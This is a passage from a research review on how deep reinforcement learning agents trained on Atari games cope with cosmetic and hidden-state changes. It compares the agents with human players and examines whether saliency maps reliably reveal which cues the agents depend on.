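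The comparison across games rests on a few cases, and most of them mix several changes. Breakout's switch recolors both the ball and the paddle, so either change might cause the damage. HackAtari already has switches that could separate some of these effects. One recolors only the opponent in Boxing, another only the objects in River Raid, and a third turns only the river red. The Boxing and Breakout switches also offer black, white, blue and green. Blüml and colleagues report none of these versions. Testing them and recording the gray values beside the scores would show whether an agent's losses grow steadily as its boxer gets darker, or whether it fails suddenly once the boxer starts to resemble the opponent.

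Changes that leave the agent's own figure alone can also ruin it. One example is the rectangle that Gamrian and Goldberg added to Breakout, which left the paddle and ball unchanged. The DQN agents of Beylier and colleagues lost nearly all their performance when only the bricks changed color, although those in the table did not.

The i-DQN agent is the hardest exception to explain because it reverses the result in Amidar. It scores 666 in the original game and 529 when the player is drawn as a paint roller, but only 70 when the enemies are drawn as pigs. In Breakout, red bricks cut its score from 259 (interval 219 to 295) to 103, while DQN, PPO and M-DQN show no clear loss. In StarGunner, i-DQN scores about the same when the mountains stand still (53,965, compared with 55,411 in the original game) but loses 83% of its margin over random play when they disappear. It uses the same type of network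 as DQN and trained for the same number of frames. Knowing a game's rules and which objects should matter in it is therefore not enough to predict which cosmetic changes will make a particular trained agent fail.

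## Do people cope with the changes that defeat the agents?

New colors might confuse anyone who has just learned a game, so an agent's failure means more if people can manage the same change. Blüml and colleagues also recruited people online to play Atari games (the paper lists 128 players in one place and 134 in another). They tested 15 games, with one altered version of each. Players practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, had a scored 15-minute session on it, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes.

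Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. If each person played a single game, each average is based on about nine people.

Most of these results show little about vision, because most of the 15 changes also affect play. Blüml and colleagues divide the changes into strict simplifications and those that keep the difficulty the same. A person who scores more after the enemies disappear has coped with an easier game. That is an achievement, given how often the agents fail at it, but it is different from coping with a change in appearance alone.

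### The purely visual changes

Boxing and Breakout are the clearest cases in which only colors changed. People scored higher in both games after the change. Most of the agents lost nearly all their skill when the boxer in Boxing or the ball and paddle in Breakout turned red, but not when only Breakout's bricks did.

An earlier and much smaller test adds Freeway. Delfosse and colleagues let at least three people play the ordinary game for five minutes and then gave them a version with cars of a single color, which they had not practiced. Their average rose, while PPO's fell. Random play scores 0 in Freeway, so the performance changes are simply

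people: (29.3 − 21.7) / 21.7 ≈ +35%

PPO: (24.6 − 31.4) / 31.4 ≈ −22%.

The 35% gain in human scores is suspiciously large. Painting all the cars one color doesn't make the road easier to cross, and it barely helped the PPO agents trained on that version, so most of the gain must come from practice or chance. With so few players, chance could account for a lot of it. In another version, where the cars drive in columns, people averaged 22.4, hardly more than on the original.

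The same reasoning applies to Boxing and Breakout. Recoloring a game might make it slightly easier to see but doesn't help players in any other way, so a higher score afterward is mainly a sign that something besides the color was also changing.

### How much of the rise is practice?

The altered version always came last, after 25 to 30 minutes of play. Practice raises the later score and fatigue lowers it, and this fixed order makes it impossible to separate either from the effect of the new picture. If practice added 20% to players' scores and the new colors then cut them by 10%, the average would still rise by 8%, and the players would seem unaffected by the recoloring.

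People improve quickly at these games. For *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play one of four games they had never played, telling them little more than which keys to use. Players beat random play within the first minute. In three of the games, they matched a professional tester who had trained for two hours within 15 minutes of starting. The learning curves show each player's best score so far, so they somewhat overstate typical play. But the averages for Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, also suggest fast learning. Players averaged 356 points in their first game and reached about 1,000 after five minutes of play.

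Blüml's players had probably passed the steepest part of this learning by the time they met the altered version, but they may still have been learning. In Amidar, one of the 15 games in the later study, Tsividis and colleagues' players were still below the tester's level after 15 minutes.

A control group that played the original game in both scored sessions would settle the matter, because any change in its scores would come from practice and fatigue alone. Having half the players start with the altered version would also help.

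### People went on learning while the agents could not

The agents' weights were frozen during the test, so an agent would make the same mistake in the last episode as in the first, whereas people could adapt throughout their 15 minutes. A 15-minute average can therefore hide a brief, sharp drop in a person's performance. Someone confused by the red boxer for the first two minutes could work out which figure was which and play normally for the remaining thirteen. The closest human equivalent to a zero-shot score would be the score from the first game after the switch, or even the first minute.

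The agents would almost certainly not have recovered even if they had been free to learn for as long as the people did. Fifteen minutes at 60 frames per second is 54,000 frames, about 0.03% of the 200 million on which Blüml's agents trained. The agents that Gamrian and Goldberg retrained on altered Breakout needed tens of millions of frames. So the frozen weights don't cause the gap between people and these agents, but they do make it harder to interpret, because people may keep up their scores by relearning very fast rather than by being undisturbed by the changes.

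Testing agents that are allowed to learn is now fast. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a set of Atari games to run on graphics processors, where a PPO agent can finish 100 million steps in under an hour. Their own test was zero-shot, however, and PPO's performance generally dropped again across 15 of the rebuilt games.

People and agents also start at different skill levels. In the 2024 test, people averaged 0.6 points in Boxing and −13.7 in Pong, while PPO averaged 90.9 and 16.0. A beginner has little skill to lose and plenty of room to improve, while an agent that already wins Boxing by 99 points out of a possible 100 can do little but get worse. Blüml's players had practiced for longer and presumably played better, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

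Canaan and Togelius (2019) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that there is no completely fair way to compare people and machines on a game. That seems right here, and one difference is too large for any change in the schedule to remove. Tsividis and colleagues point out that people come to an Atari game with a working visual system, while the network has to learn to see from the game itself.

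### Pictures that do defeat people

If people cope with recolored games because of what they already know about the visual world, they should struggle when a game's graphics make that knowledge useless. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a purpose-built platform game, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways. The changes were strictly cosmetic, since the layout, the rewards and the shortest route stayed the same.

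A separate group of 120 recruits played each version. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but were not told the goal. They had up to 30 minutes and earned a dollar for finishing.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain colored blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
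| Misleading objects, such as a coin in place of the enemy and spikes in place of the key | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this knowledge masked at once | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

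Plain blocks slow people down partly because people can no longer tell what the game is about. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when blocks replaced both. The decoys are worse because they also hide where the objects are, so a player who has found one useful block still has little idea where to look for the next.

In the last version, people moved around almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment to $2.25. Many players said they could solve the game only by memorizing it. The players who quit were probably not the fastest, so 20 minutes may well be an underestimate.

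Losing familiar objects does not always do this much harm. When Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds, fish and other animals in Frostbite, first-game scores averaged 417 points, compared with 356 for the normal picture, and the difference was not significant. The confidence intervals are wide, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. There is good reason to expect a small effect, though, because the water, ice floes and igloo remained recognizable. Knowing that something is a bird is also little help in a game where birds push the player around, whereas a player who recognizes a key and a door can guess most of the rules.

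Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning agent on the redrawn versions, mainly to check that the new pictures were not just harder to process. The large game was too hard for the algorithms of the time, so they used a smaller one. Plain A3C still came nowhere near solving it in 10 million steps, so they used an agent with a curiosity bonus, an extra reward that encourages it to explore. This agent learned about equally fast with or without recognizable objects, decoys and misleading backgrounds. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional layers, which apply the same filters everywhere on the screen and so treat similar-looking things alike from the start. The averages cover five successful runs and exclude any that failed.

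Dubey and colleagues trained a new agent on each version of the game, so no agent had an old look to depend on. Their experiment measures how quickly an agent learns a game from a given kind of picture. In the HackAtari experiment, Blüml and colleagues measured what happens when the picture changes after training. An agent could easily do well on the first test and fail the second. The human players were also new to every version, so their times measure learning too. Dubey and colleagues' result therefore doesn't reverse the HackAtari result by showing that people are brittle and the agent is robust.

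### What people bring to a recolored game

Together, the two studies suggest that how well people cope depends on which visual features a change preserves. A red boxer is still shaped like a boxer, stands out as a separate object and moves when the player pushes the stick. HackAtari's recolorings preserve all of these features. Dubey's most damaging versions remove many of them, and people then take many times as long to finish a game whose rules haven't changed. So people rely heavily on how a game looks, but on features that a change of color rarely affects.

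Being able to experiment may also help people. A player unsure which boxer is theirs can push the stick left and see which one moves. A frozen network that receives only the last quarter-second of play, without a record of its own actions, has no comparable way to find out. This explanation is a guess, since neither study tested it directly.

Some of the relevant knowledge seems to develop very early. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a basic notion of separate objects by two months, begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and become good at recognizing particular objects only at around 18 to 24 months. The players' losses follow roughly the same order. Hiding which things were objects hurt most, followed by removing similarity, then disguising what the objects were. However, this ranking comes from one game, and the first two conditions produced almost identical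 finishing times.

Strong expectations can also make people do worse than they would with no picture. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Human-level but not human-like* that people solved a game much faster when they could see only their own position than when they saw a full picture that kept them from using their usual assumptions. In a small test from the 2018 study, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They never found the rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program moving at random earned almost four times as much.

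Neither study includes the most direct human counterpart to the agents' test, which would let people master Dubey's ordinary game, then switch them to the decoys and misleading textures and record their first attempt. These players would have an advantage over the original participants because they would already know the goal and the route. The nearest thing to such a test is an anecdote from Dubey and colleagues, who had played an earlier version of their game hundreds of times. They found it extremely hard to finish a version with all the visual knowledge masked, gravity reversed and the keys reassigned at random.

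## What do experiments that alter the game's hidden state show?

Instead of recoloring a game, an experimenter can keep its visual style and change the situation, for instance by moving an enemy, filling in part of a maze or shifting a wall by one pixel. Every object looks the same as it did in training, but the arrangement is new.

Altering the game's hidden state has several advantages over editing pixels. Most pixel edits correspond to nothing that could happen in the game, and nobody expects an agent to play well on random noise. Moving an enemy produces a situation that the game's rules still cover. The experimenter can also change one element and hold everything else fixed, so any loss of score must come from that element. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that, unlike an attacker, they don't search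 for the most harmful change, so an agent that fails their tests has failed on an ordinary one.

Changing the game's hidden state alters more than its appearance, so an agent may score lower because the game has become harder. The new situation also looks different on the screen, so we can't tell from a low score alone whether the network failed to recognize what was there or recognized it and chose a bad action. These experiments can show whether an agent's skill extends to situations slightly different from those in training, and which element of the game it depends on. They don't directly test the effect of changing colors or backgrounds.

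### An Amidar that experimenters can edit

Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar, called Intervenidar. The player earns points the first time it crosses each of the grid's 88 line segments, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches the player. An experimenter can choose which segments are already filled, where the player and enemies stand, and how the enemies move. By default, every game begins from the same position and a lookup table fixes where each enemy is at each moment, so an agent that repeats its moves gets exactly the same game.

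Witty and colleagues sort the game's states by how a trained agent could come across them:

- **On-policy states** are those the agent regularly reaches when it follows its own policy from the normal start.
- **Off-policy states** are those that some other way of playing would reach from the same start.
- **Unreachable states** are allowed by the rules, but no sequence of moves from the normal start leads to them. A board with a distant segment already filled on the first frame is an example.

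The last category, unreachable states, matters because an agent could, in a small enough game, visit every reachable state during training and store the best action for each in a table. It would then play perfectly from any off-policy state without generalizing. An unreachable state is certain to be new to the agent, even if the tester has no record of the agent's training.

The study uses two measures. Total accumulated reward is the sum of the rewards that the agent can expect to collect from the test state onward, without discounting. The other measure compares the network's prediction with what happens:

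value-estimate error = v̂(s) − v(s)

Here v̂(s) is the network's estimate of the future score from state s, and v(s) is the score the agent's own policy earns on average from there. If the network predicts 20 and the agent averages 5, the error is +15. Total reward depends partly on how many points are available from a state, so even a perfect player would earn little from a hopeless position. The error avoids this problem because it is near zero when the network correctly predicts a low score.

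The agents were DQNs with several improvements that were standard by 2018. Witty and colleagues trained the main agent until its reward leveled off, after about 50 million actions.

### Five small changes

All five changes take effect before play begins. Witty and colleagues also trained an agent on each altered version to check that it was playable. The table gives each of these agents' reward as a share of the baseline.

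| Change | Reward of an agent trained on the changed version |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment at a random place | 94% |
| Shift one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four line segments | 77% |
| Start the player at a random free spot away from the enemies | 90% |

The agent trained on the ordinary game did worst with filled segments and with new starting positions. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed a single segment. In one example, filling one of the 88 segments cut its reward to about a tenth. That segment is roughly 1% of the board, and filling it brings the player closer to finishing the level, so the lost points can't explain the drop. The difficulty of these versions can't explain it either, since agents trained on them reached 77% and 90% of the baseline.

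Removing enemies should make the game easier, yet the agent trained on that version reached only 14% of the baseline. That training run may have gone wrong, or the version may be hard for this algorithm in some way that isn't obvious. Either way, a low score by the ordinary agent on this version is weak evidence that it failed to generalize, because even the agent trained on the version played poorly.

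The same problem affects two of the HackAtari results. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues removed the barrels from Donkey Kong and the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on the ordinary games scored 0 in both modified versions, while people averaged 50,000 and 12,200 points, respectively. But PPO agents trained on these easier versions also scored 0. The scores are therefore evidence about what PPO can learn in 10 million frames, but they can't be used to determine whether its skill transfers.

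### Overconfidence in unfamiliar states

In the ordinary game, the network's value estimates were about right, with small errors in both directions. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated value, and its overestimates were largest where the agent received the least reward.

Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because if the estimate stays near its usual level whatever the state, every point the agent fails to earn adds a point to the error. Witty and colleagues also divide the error by the total reward in their comparison, which magnifies it when the reward is low. The overestimates still matter in practice, because they mean that the network's own prediction can't be used to foresee failure. The network can predict a much better result even when the agent is about to stand still until an enemy reaches it.

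Witty and colleagues also compared the activity in the network's last layer between test states and training states. Filled segments and new starting positions, the two changes that hurt performance most, produced activity far from anything in training. The network seems to have failed because it represented nearly identical boards very differently, rather than because it represented different boards as the same.

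Off-policy states did less harm than unreachable ones. Episodes generally lasted longer, and the value errors were smaller. To create off-policy states, the researchers had the agent take over partway through a game begun by a person or another trained agent, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own game.

### What made the Amidar agent less brittle

Taking 50 random actions at the start of each training episode helped most. It almost doubled the total reward under all five changes and in games where the agent took over from human players, and the resulting agent beat the baseline in every condition. With a shifted enemy, it came close to the agent trained specifically on that version. But where reward had fallen tenfold, doubling it would bring it to only a fifth of the normal score.

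Longer training slightly reduced the agent's ability to handle the changes, though it raised the score on the ordinary game. Shrinking the network sometimes helped, especially halving its fully connected layers.

These results make sense because the game always starts the same way and its enemies follow a timetable, so the agent mostly sees boards along its usual route, plus those it reaches through random exploratory moves. More training could concentrate its experience on that route, while random starts spread it out. This predictability also limits how far the results apply. Intervenidar is deterministic, whereas Blüml and colleagues evaluated agents with sticky actions, which keep disturbing the route. Agents trained in Intervenidar may therefore be more brittle than agents that learned in a less predictable game.

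Training with random starts did not clearly improve what the convolutional layers learned. Witty and colleagues froze those layers and retrained the rest of each network for 25 million steps against enemies that moved by a different rule. The agents with random starts had no consistent advantage.

### Toybox, a general tool for editing games

Two members of the Amidar team later helped build a more general tool, *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019). It rebuilds Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a researcher can pause a game at any point, export its complete state, edit it and resume play. An earlier paper, *ToyBox* (2018), presents the software as a means of acceptance testing, which is checking a finished product before anyone relies on it.

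A rebuilt game only approximates the original, so Tosch and colleagues tested how closely the two matched. They trained 30 agents per game, ten with each of three policy-gradient algorithms, on both the originals and the copies. The agents reached similar scores and ranked in roughly the same order on both versions. Space Invaders was the exception because its copy contains only the first level, so the scores are not comparable.

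The first experiment with Toybox is a counterexample to the Amidar results. A PPO agent trained on Breakout was tested with the ball launched at 72 angles, five degrees apart, most of which it had probably never seen at launch. It coped with most of them, though its scores varied a lot, so keeping the ball in play evidently didn't depend on a few memorized trajectories. A horizontal launch earned nothing, but only because the ball then bounces between the side walls forever. With a vertical launch, the agent sometimes hit the ball straight up from the center of its paddle repeatedly without making progress.

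Good Breakout agents often open a hole at one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind the bricks and clears many of them quickly, which observers have described as deliberate tunneling. To test this, Tosch and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column and timed how long the agent took to hit the last one, repeating this for every brick. An agent that aimed for tunnels should finish any such column quickly. The agent did so for one column near the center and was somewhat faster in a few nearby places, but it took about equally long to hit each of the other bricks. It sent the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like. This may help explain why painting all the bricks red did so little damage to several agents, since an agent that doesn't aim at particular bricks would depend little on their appearance.

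Tosch and colleagues tested an A2C-trained agent in Amidar after changing the enemies to turn at random, chase the player on sight or follow another fixed rule. They also placed the enemies close to the player at the start. The agent still did surprisingly well, but the researchers noticed that it was using its jump button, which lets the player pass enemies safely, at the beginning of the game. Without the jump, it died quickly under every movement rule except the one used in training. The researchers conclude that the agents may have memorized the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies. Chasing enemies are harder for any player, so the agent's failure against random ones is better evidence for this conclusion.

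*JAXtari*, the 2026 collection of rebuilt games, extends the approach to more than 45 titles. It allows changes that can't be made by overwriting the console's working memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game doesn't store there. However, Delfosse and colleagues note that small implementation differences are enough to stop a trained policy from transferring directly between two independent versions of a game. Researchers therefore have to test existing agents on altered versions of the original games and train new agents for the rebuilt ones.

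### Breakout with a different layout

Before either tool existed, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, built several Breakout variants with different layouts but the same rules for the ball. They used these variants to compare A3C with their own program, which learns the rules of a game instead of a policy.

A Schema Network receives a list of objects and their properties. It uses experience to learn small cause-and-effect rules, each of which predicts what will happen to an object based on its neighbors and the player's action. To play, it picks a reward that seems reachable and works backward through these rules to find actions that lead to it. It doesn't need a new policy for a new layout because it can plan again with the same rules.

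The table gives average points per episode for agents that had no training on the new layouts. Scores can be negative because an agent loses points when it drops a ball. One version of A3C received only the image, while the other also received 34 image layers marking the shapes of objects and the parts of the paddle.

| Layout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object layers | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
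| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that reappears in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The raised paddle is the most striking case because it barely changes the task. The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the standard game, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. This suggests that the new layouts are a fair test, since a player can learn enough from ordinary Breakout to play them.

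The A3C scores are harder to interpret. Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, whereas Gamrian and Goldberg's A3C agent needed 43 million to reach 300 points. Kansky and colleagues also give no A3C score for the standard game, so readers can't calculate how much the new layouts reduced its performance. The averages come from the best two of five training runs, and the scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points for the image-only agent with the raised paddle. The comparison also favors the Schema Network in one respect, because it received a clean list of objects and didn't have to learn to recognize them in images.

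Another experiment tested whether the programs had learned what causes a reward. During training, they gained a point for hitting bricks of six colors and lost a point for hitting bricks of two other colors, which were scattered at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side when it could and averaged 5.77 points. A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.80 from the image alone and 1.55 with the object layers. Kansky and colleagues report that both methods had converged in training, so too little training is a less likely explanation for A3C's lower scores here.

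### An opponent that stands still

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above, so its height on the screen is almost the same as the ball's, with a short delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded both heights every tenth frame across 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent could return most shots by lining up its paddle with the opponent's, without using the ball's position.

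They noticed this because they had built an agent whose decisions a person can read. The agent takes a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and uses a decision tree to choose an action from those relations. In the Pong example they inspected, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

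To test the idea, the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. Unlike the other changes in this group of experiments, this one is purely cosmetic. Both the readable agents and ordinary image-based PPO agents fell to the level of random play. The researchers then trained readable agents without any information about the opponent. These agents scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, about the same as the 17.2 scored by agents with that information, and they could also play against the invisible opponent. The test was therefore fair, since a player can evidently win without seeing the opponent.

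Blüml and colleagues used a HackAtari version that leaves the opponent visible but freezes it whenever the ball is heading toward the agent. The opponent therefore stops being a useful guide when the agent has to get its paddle into position.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
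| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions, so DQN loses 86% of its margin over random play and PPO loses 85%. The altered game isn't harder. In the 2024 HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained against the frozen opponent scored 18.1, slightly more than the 16.0 scored by agents trained and tested on ordinary Pong. Agents trained on ordinary Pong scored −12.6 against the frozen opponent. In the study by Blüml and colleagues, people lost badly in both versions but did about as well on the altered game, averaging −12.2, as on the ordinary one, where they averaged −15.2.

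IMPALA is the exception. Its confidence intervals for the two versions overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10), so it may not have lost any skill. The correlation was also present in its training, so an agent can learn Pong without depending on it.

The decision tree is direct evidence of the shortcut only for the readable agents. For the others, the shortcut is a convincing explanation but not the only possible one. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is almost never far from the ball's height. Freezing it creates images unlike those in training, and a network might respond badly to them even if it normally relied on the ball. Saliency maps of image-based agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so they don't settle whether these agents use the shortcut. A more direct test would place the opponent at random heights and record whether the agent's paddle moves toward the opponent or the ball.

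### Shields moved by a pixel

In Space Invaders, the player fires at rows of descending aliens from behind three shields. The table shows how agents trained on the original game scored after Blüml and colleagues moved the shields to the right.

| Agent | Original | Shields moved one pixel | Shields moved three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
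| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

A one-pixel shift is about half a pixel in the network's smaller input picture, where it mainly causes slight changes in the shades of gray along the shields' edges. DQN still appears to lose about 70% of its margin over random play. That figure is uncertain because the score intervals nearly overlap, at 2,305 to 7,020 on the original game and 949 to 2,302 after the shift. The three-pixel result is much clearer, with a score interval of 322 to 684 and a loss of about 91%.

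The three agents that lose most of their score when the shields move three pixels are all DQN or variants of it. PPO's scores overlap across all three versions of the game, and so do IMPALA's. PPO's score had less room to fall, since it was only about a third of DQN's on the original game, but a low starting score can't explain IMPALA's stability, because IMPALA has the highest scores in every version. People averaged 238 points on the original game and 287 with the shields moved three pixels, so the move didn't visibly hurt their scores either.

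The shift might hurt DQN because the network responds badly to a slightly different picture, or because the agent keeps firing from the same spots and hits a shield that used to be just out of the way. The second explanation fits what Tosch and colleagues saw in their rebuilt Space Invaders. When they removed two of the three shields, and then all of them, the agent kept spending its time in the same places. But their copy is so easy that even random play does fairly well, so an agent had little reason to learn how to use the shields.

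The 2024 HackAtari experiments also included a version of the original game without shields. The score of PPO agents trained with shields fell from 724 to 496 in this version, while PPO agents trained without shields reached 1,181. An agent that adapts to the missing shields can therefore score more, but the agents trained with shields did not adapt. Blüml and colleagues do not report scores for agents trained with the shifted shields. Recording where DQN's shots land after the shift would show whether they now hit the shields. Redrawing the shields one pixel to the right without changing their position in the game's hidden state would test the effect of the picture alone.

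## Can saliency maps reveal which cues an agent depends on?

Researchers showed that Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle, but they first had to suspect this and then build a version of the game to test it. Saliency maps might help researchers form such suspicions. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence a network's output on a given frame, and researchers can compute one for a trained agent without altering the game.

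### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

The most direct way to find out whether part of a picture matters is to spoil it and see how much the network's output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with A3C agents that receive an 80 by 80 grayscale image:

1. Make a blurred copy of the current frame.
2. Pick a point and blend the blurred copy into the original around it, most strongly at the point itself and hardly at all more than 10 or 15 pixels away.
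3. Run the network on the original and on the spoiled frame, and compare the raw scores it gives the actions before it turns them into probabilities. The saliency of the point is half the sum of the squared differences.
4. Repeat this for points five pixels apart, which takes 256 blurs per frame, and enlarge the resulting grid into a heat map.

Suppose the network scores three actions at 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes the scores to 1, 1 and 1. The ball's saliency is ½ × (1² + 0² + 1²) = 1. If blurring a corner of the screen changes only the last score, from 0 to 0.1, the corner's saliency is 0.005 and it stays dark on the map. The same procedure with the value estimate V(s) gives a second map, which shows what influences the network's prediction of future game score.

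Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because covering a region with a gray square adds new edges. But blurring a patch of uniform black leaves it unchanged, so an empty area gets a saliency of zero. The middle of the Breakout screen would therefore look irrelevant on such a map, although adding a rectangle there ruined the performance of the agent that Gamrian and Goldberg tested.

### Passing relevance back through the network

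Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, leaves the picture alone and traces the output backward. It starts with the network's output value and divides it among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed. Each of those units then divides its share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. For a unit i in one layer and the units j in the layer above, the rule is

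R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_k q_kj) · R_j,

where R is relevance and q_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

Beylier and colleagues, who used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as their main method, count only positive contributions in the Atari networks. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received +2, +1 and −1 from three units below it, those three units get relevances of 4, 2 and 0. At the first layer, each pixel's share of the relevance depends only on the squared connection weights, so even a black pixel, whose value is 0, can receive relevance.

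To compare whole agents, Beylier and colleagues turn these maps into percentages. They find the units in the last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of the output's relevance, trace each one back to the pixels, and add up the relevance that falls on each labeled object. In Breakout, the objects are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. They average the results over 50 fixed inputs and call each object's share "attention". The main figures leave out the background, so 60% attention to the bricks means 60% of the relevance that falls on labeled objects.

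### A cue planted on purpose

Saliency maps are hard to check because researchers usually don't know which cues a network uses. Greydanus and colleagues got around this by planting a cue. They added a few pixels to the top of each frame to encode the action that a strong "expert" agent was most likely to choose, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. An agent could do this well by reading the hint pixels and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels were random.

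After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baselines in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Greydanus and colleagues couldn't distinguish the agents that could use the hint pixels from the control agents by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, with the hint pixels standing out for the agents that could use them. The control agents also had pixels in that place, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned.

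The maps also helped non-experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The hint-reading agent | 15 | 8 |
| The control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a cue, but the test was easy. The hints gave away the whole answer and appeared where nothing else happens, so anyone who sees an agent respond to them knows that something is wrong. A real shortcut may be harder to spot because it may involve an object that a good player would also watch.

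In Pong, for example, Blüml and colleagues point out that saliency maps highlighting the ball and both paddles suggest sensible play, even though the PPO agents fail once the opponent is hidden. If a map highlights the opponent's paddle, blurring or removing that paddle would change the network's output. The map doesn't show whether the network uses the paddle to plan a difficult shot or as a stand-in for the ball's height.

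The map for Greydanus and colleagues' own Pong agent was very different. As the ball approached, it highlighted almost nothing but the agent's paddle. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfit to its opponent. That may be right, but they didn't test it by altering the opponent.

### Most explanations went untested

Researchers usually did not test the claims they based on saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents' behavior. These papers made 46 such claims, 40 of which offered an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three came with any further experimental evidence. Eight of the 46 were from Greydanus and colleagues, including the one about Pong, and none of those eight had been tested.

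Some claims would be hard to test at all. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. One of the three tested claims needed only a simple test. The researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorizing positions, so they added a pellet right next to its usual route. The agent went past without eating it.

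Atrey and colleagues then ran three tests of their own on A2C agents playing Toybox's rebuilt Atari games. For each test, they computed saliency maps in three ways: by blurring, by masking whole objects, and by taking the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

Atrey and colleagues first examined tunneling in Breakout. On some frames, the saliency map highlights the gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. If so, the map should also highlight a gap elsewhere. But the highlighting didn't follow the gap when they mirrored the wall, or when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. When they slid the wall sideways, the gap became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right.

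The map may still be accurate here. The network could be responding to that part of the screen, and the mistake would be to conclude that it responds to tunnels in general. That would agree with Tosch and colleagues' column experiment, in which a Breakout agent sent the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like.

The second test is the most relevant to cosmetic changes. In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the number to zero every few steps, replaced it with random values, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward in every case, though by different amounts, and usually because it died early. So the map had correctly highlighted something the agent depended on, even though no person would need it to play.

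But the maps barely changed from one version to another, even though the agent's results did, so how brightly the score lit up did not predict how much harm a given change would do. The agent likely depends on the score because this version of Amidar always runs the same way, so the score shows how far the agent has come along its usual route. Atrey and colleagues raise a similar possibility. This explanation would also account for why Breakout agents could cope when a timer replaced the score, since Breakout's score is much less useful for deciding what to do next.

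The third test examined the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relationship, with correlations between distance and saliency ranging from −0.30 to +0.12 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations stayed between −0.07 and +0.04.

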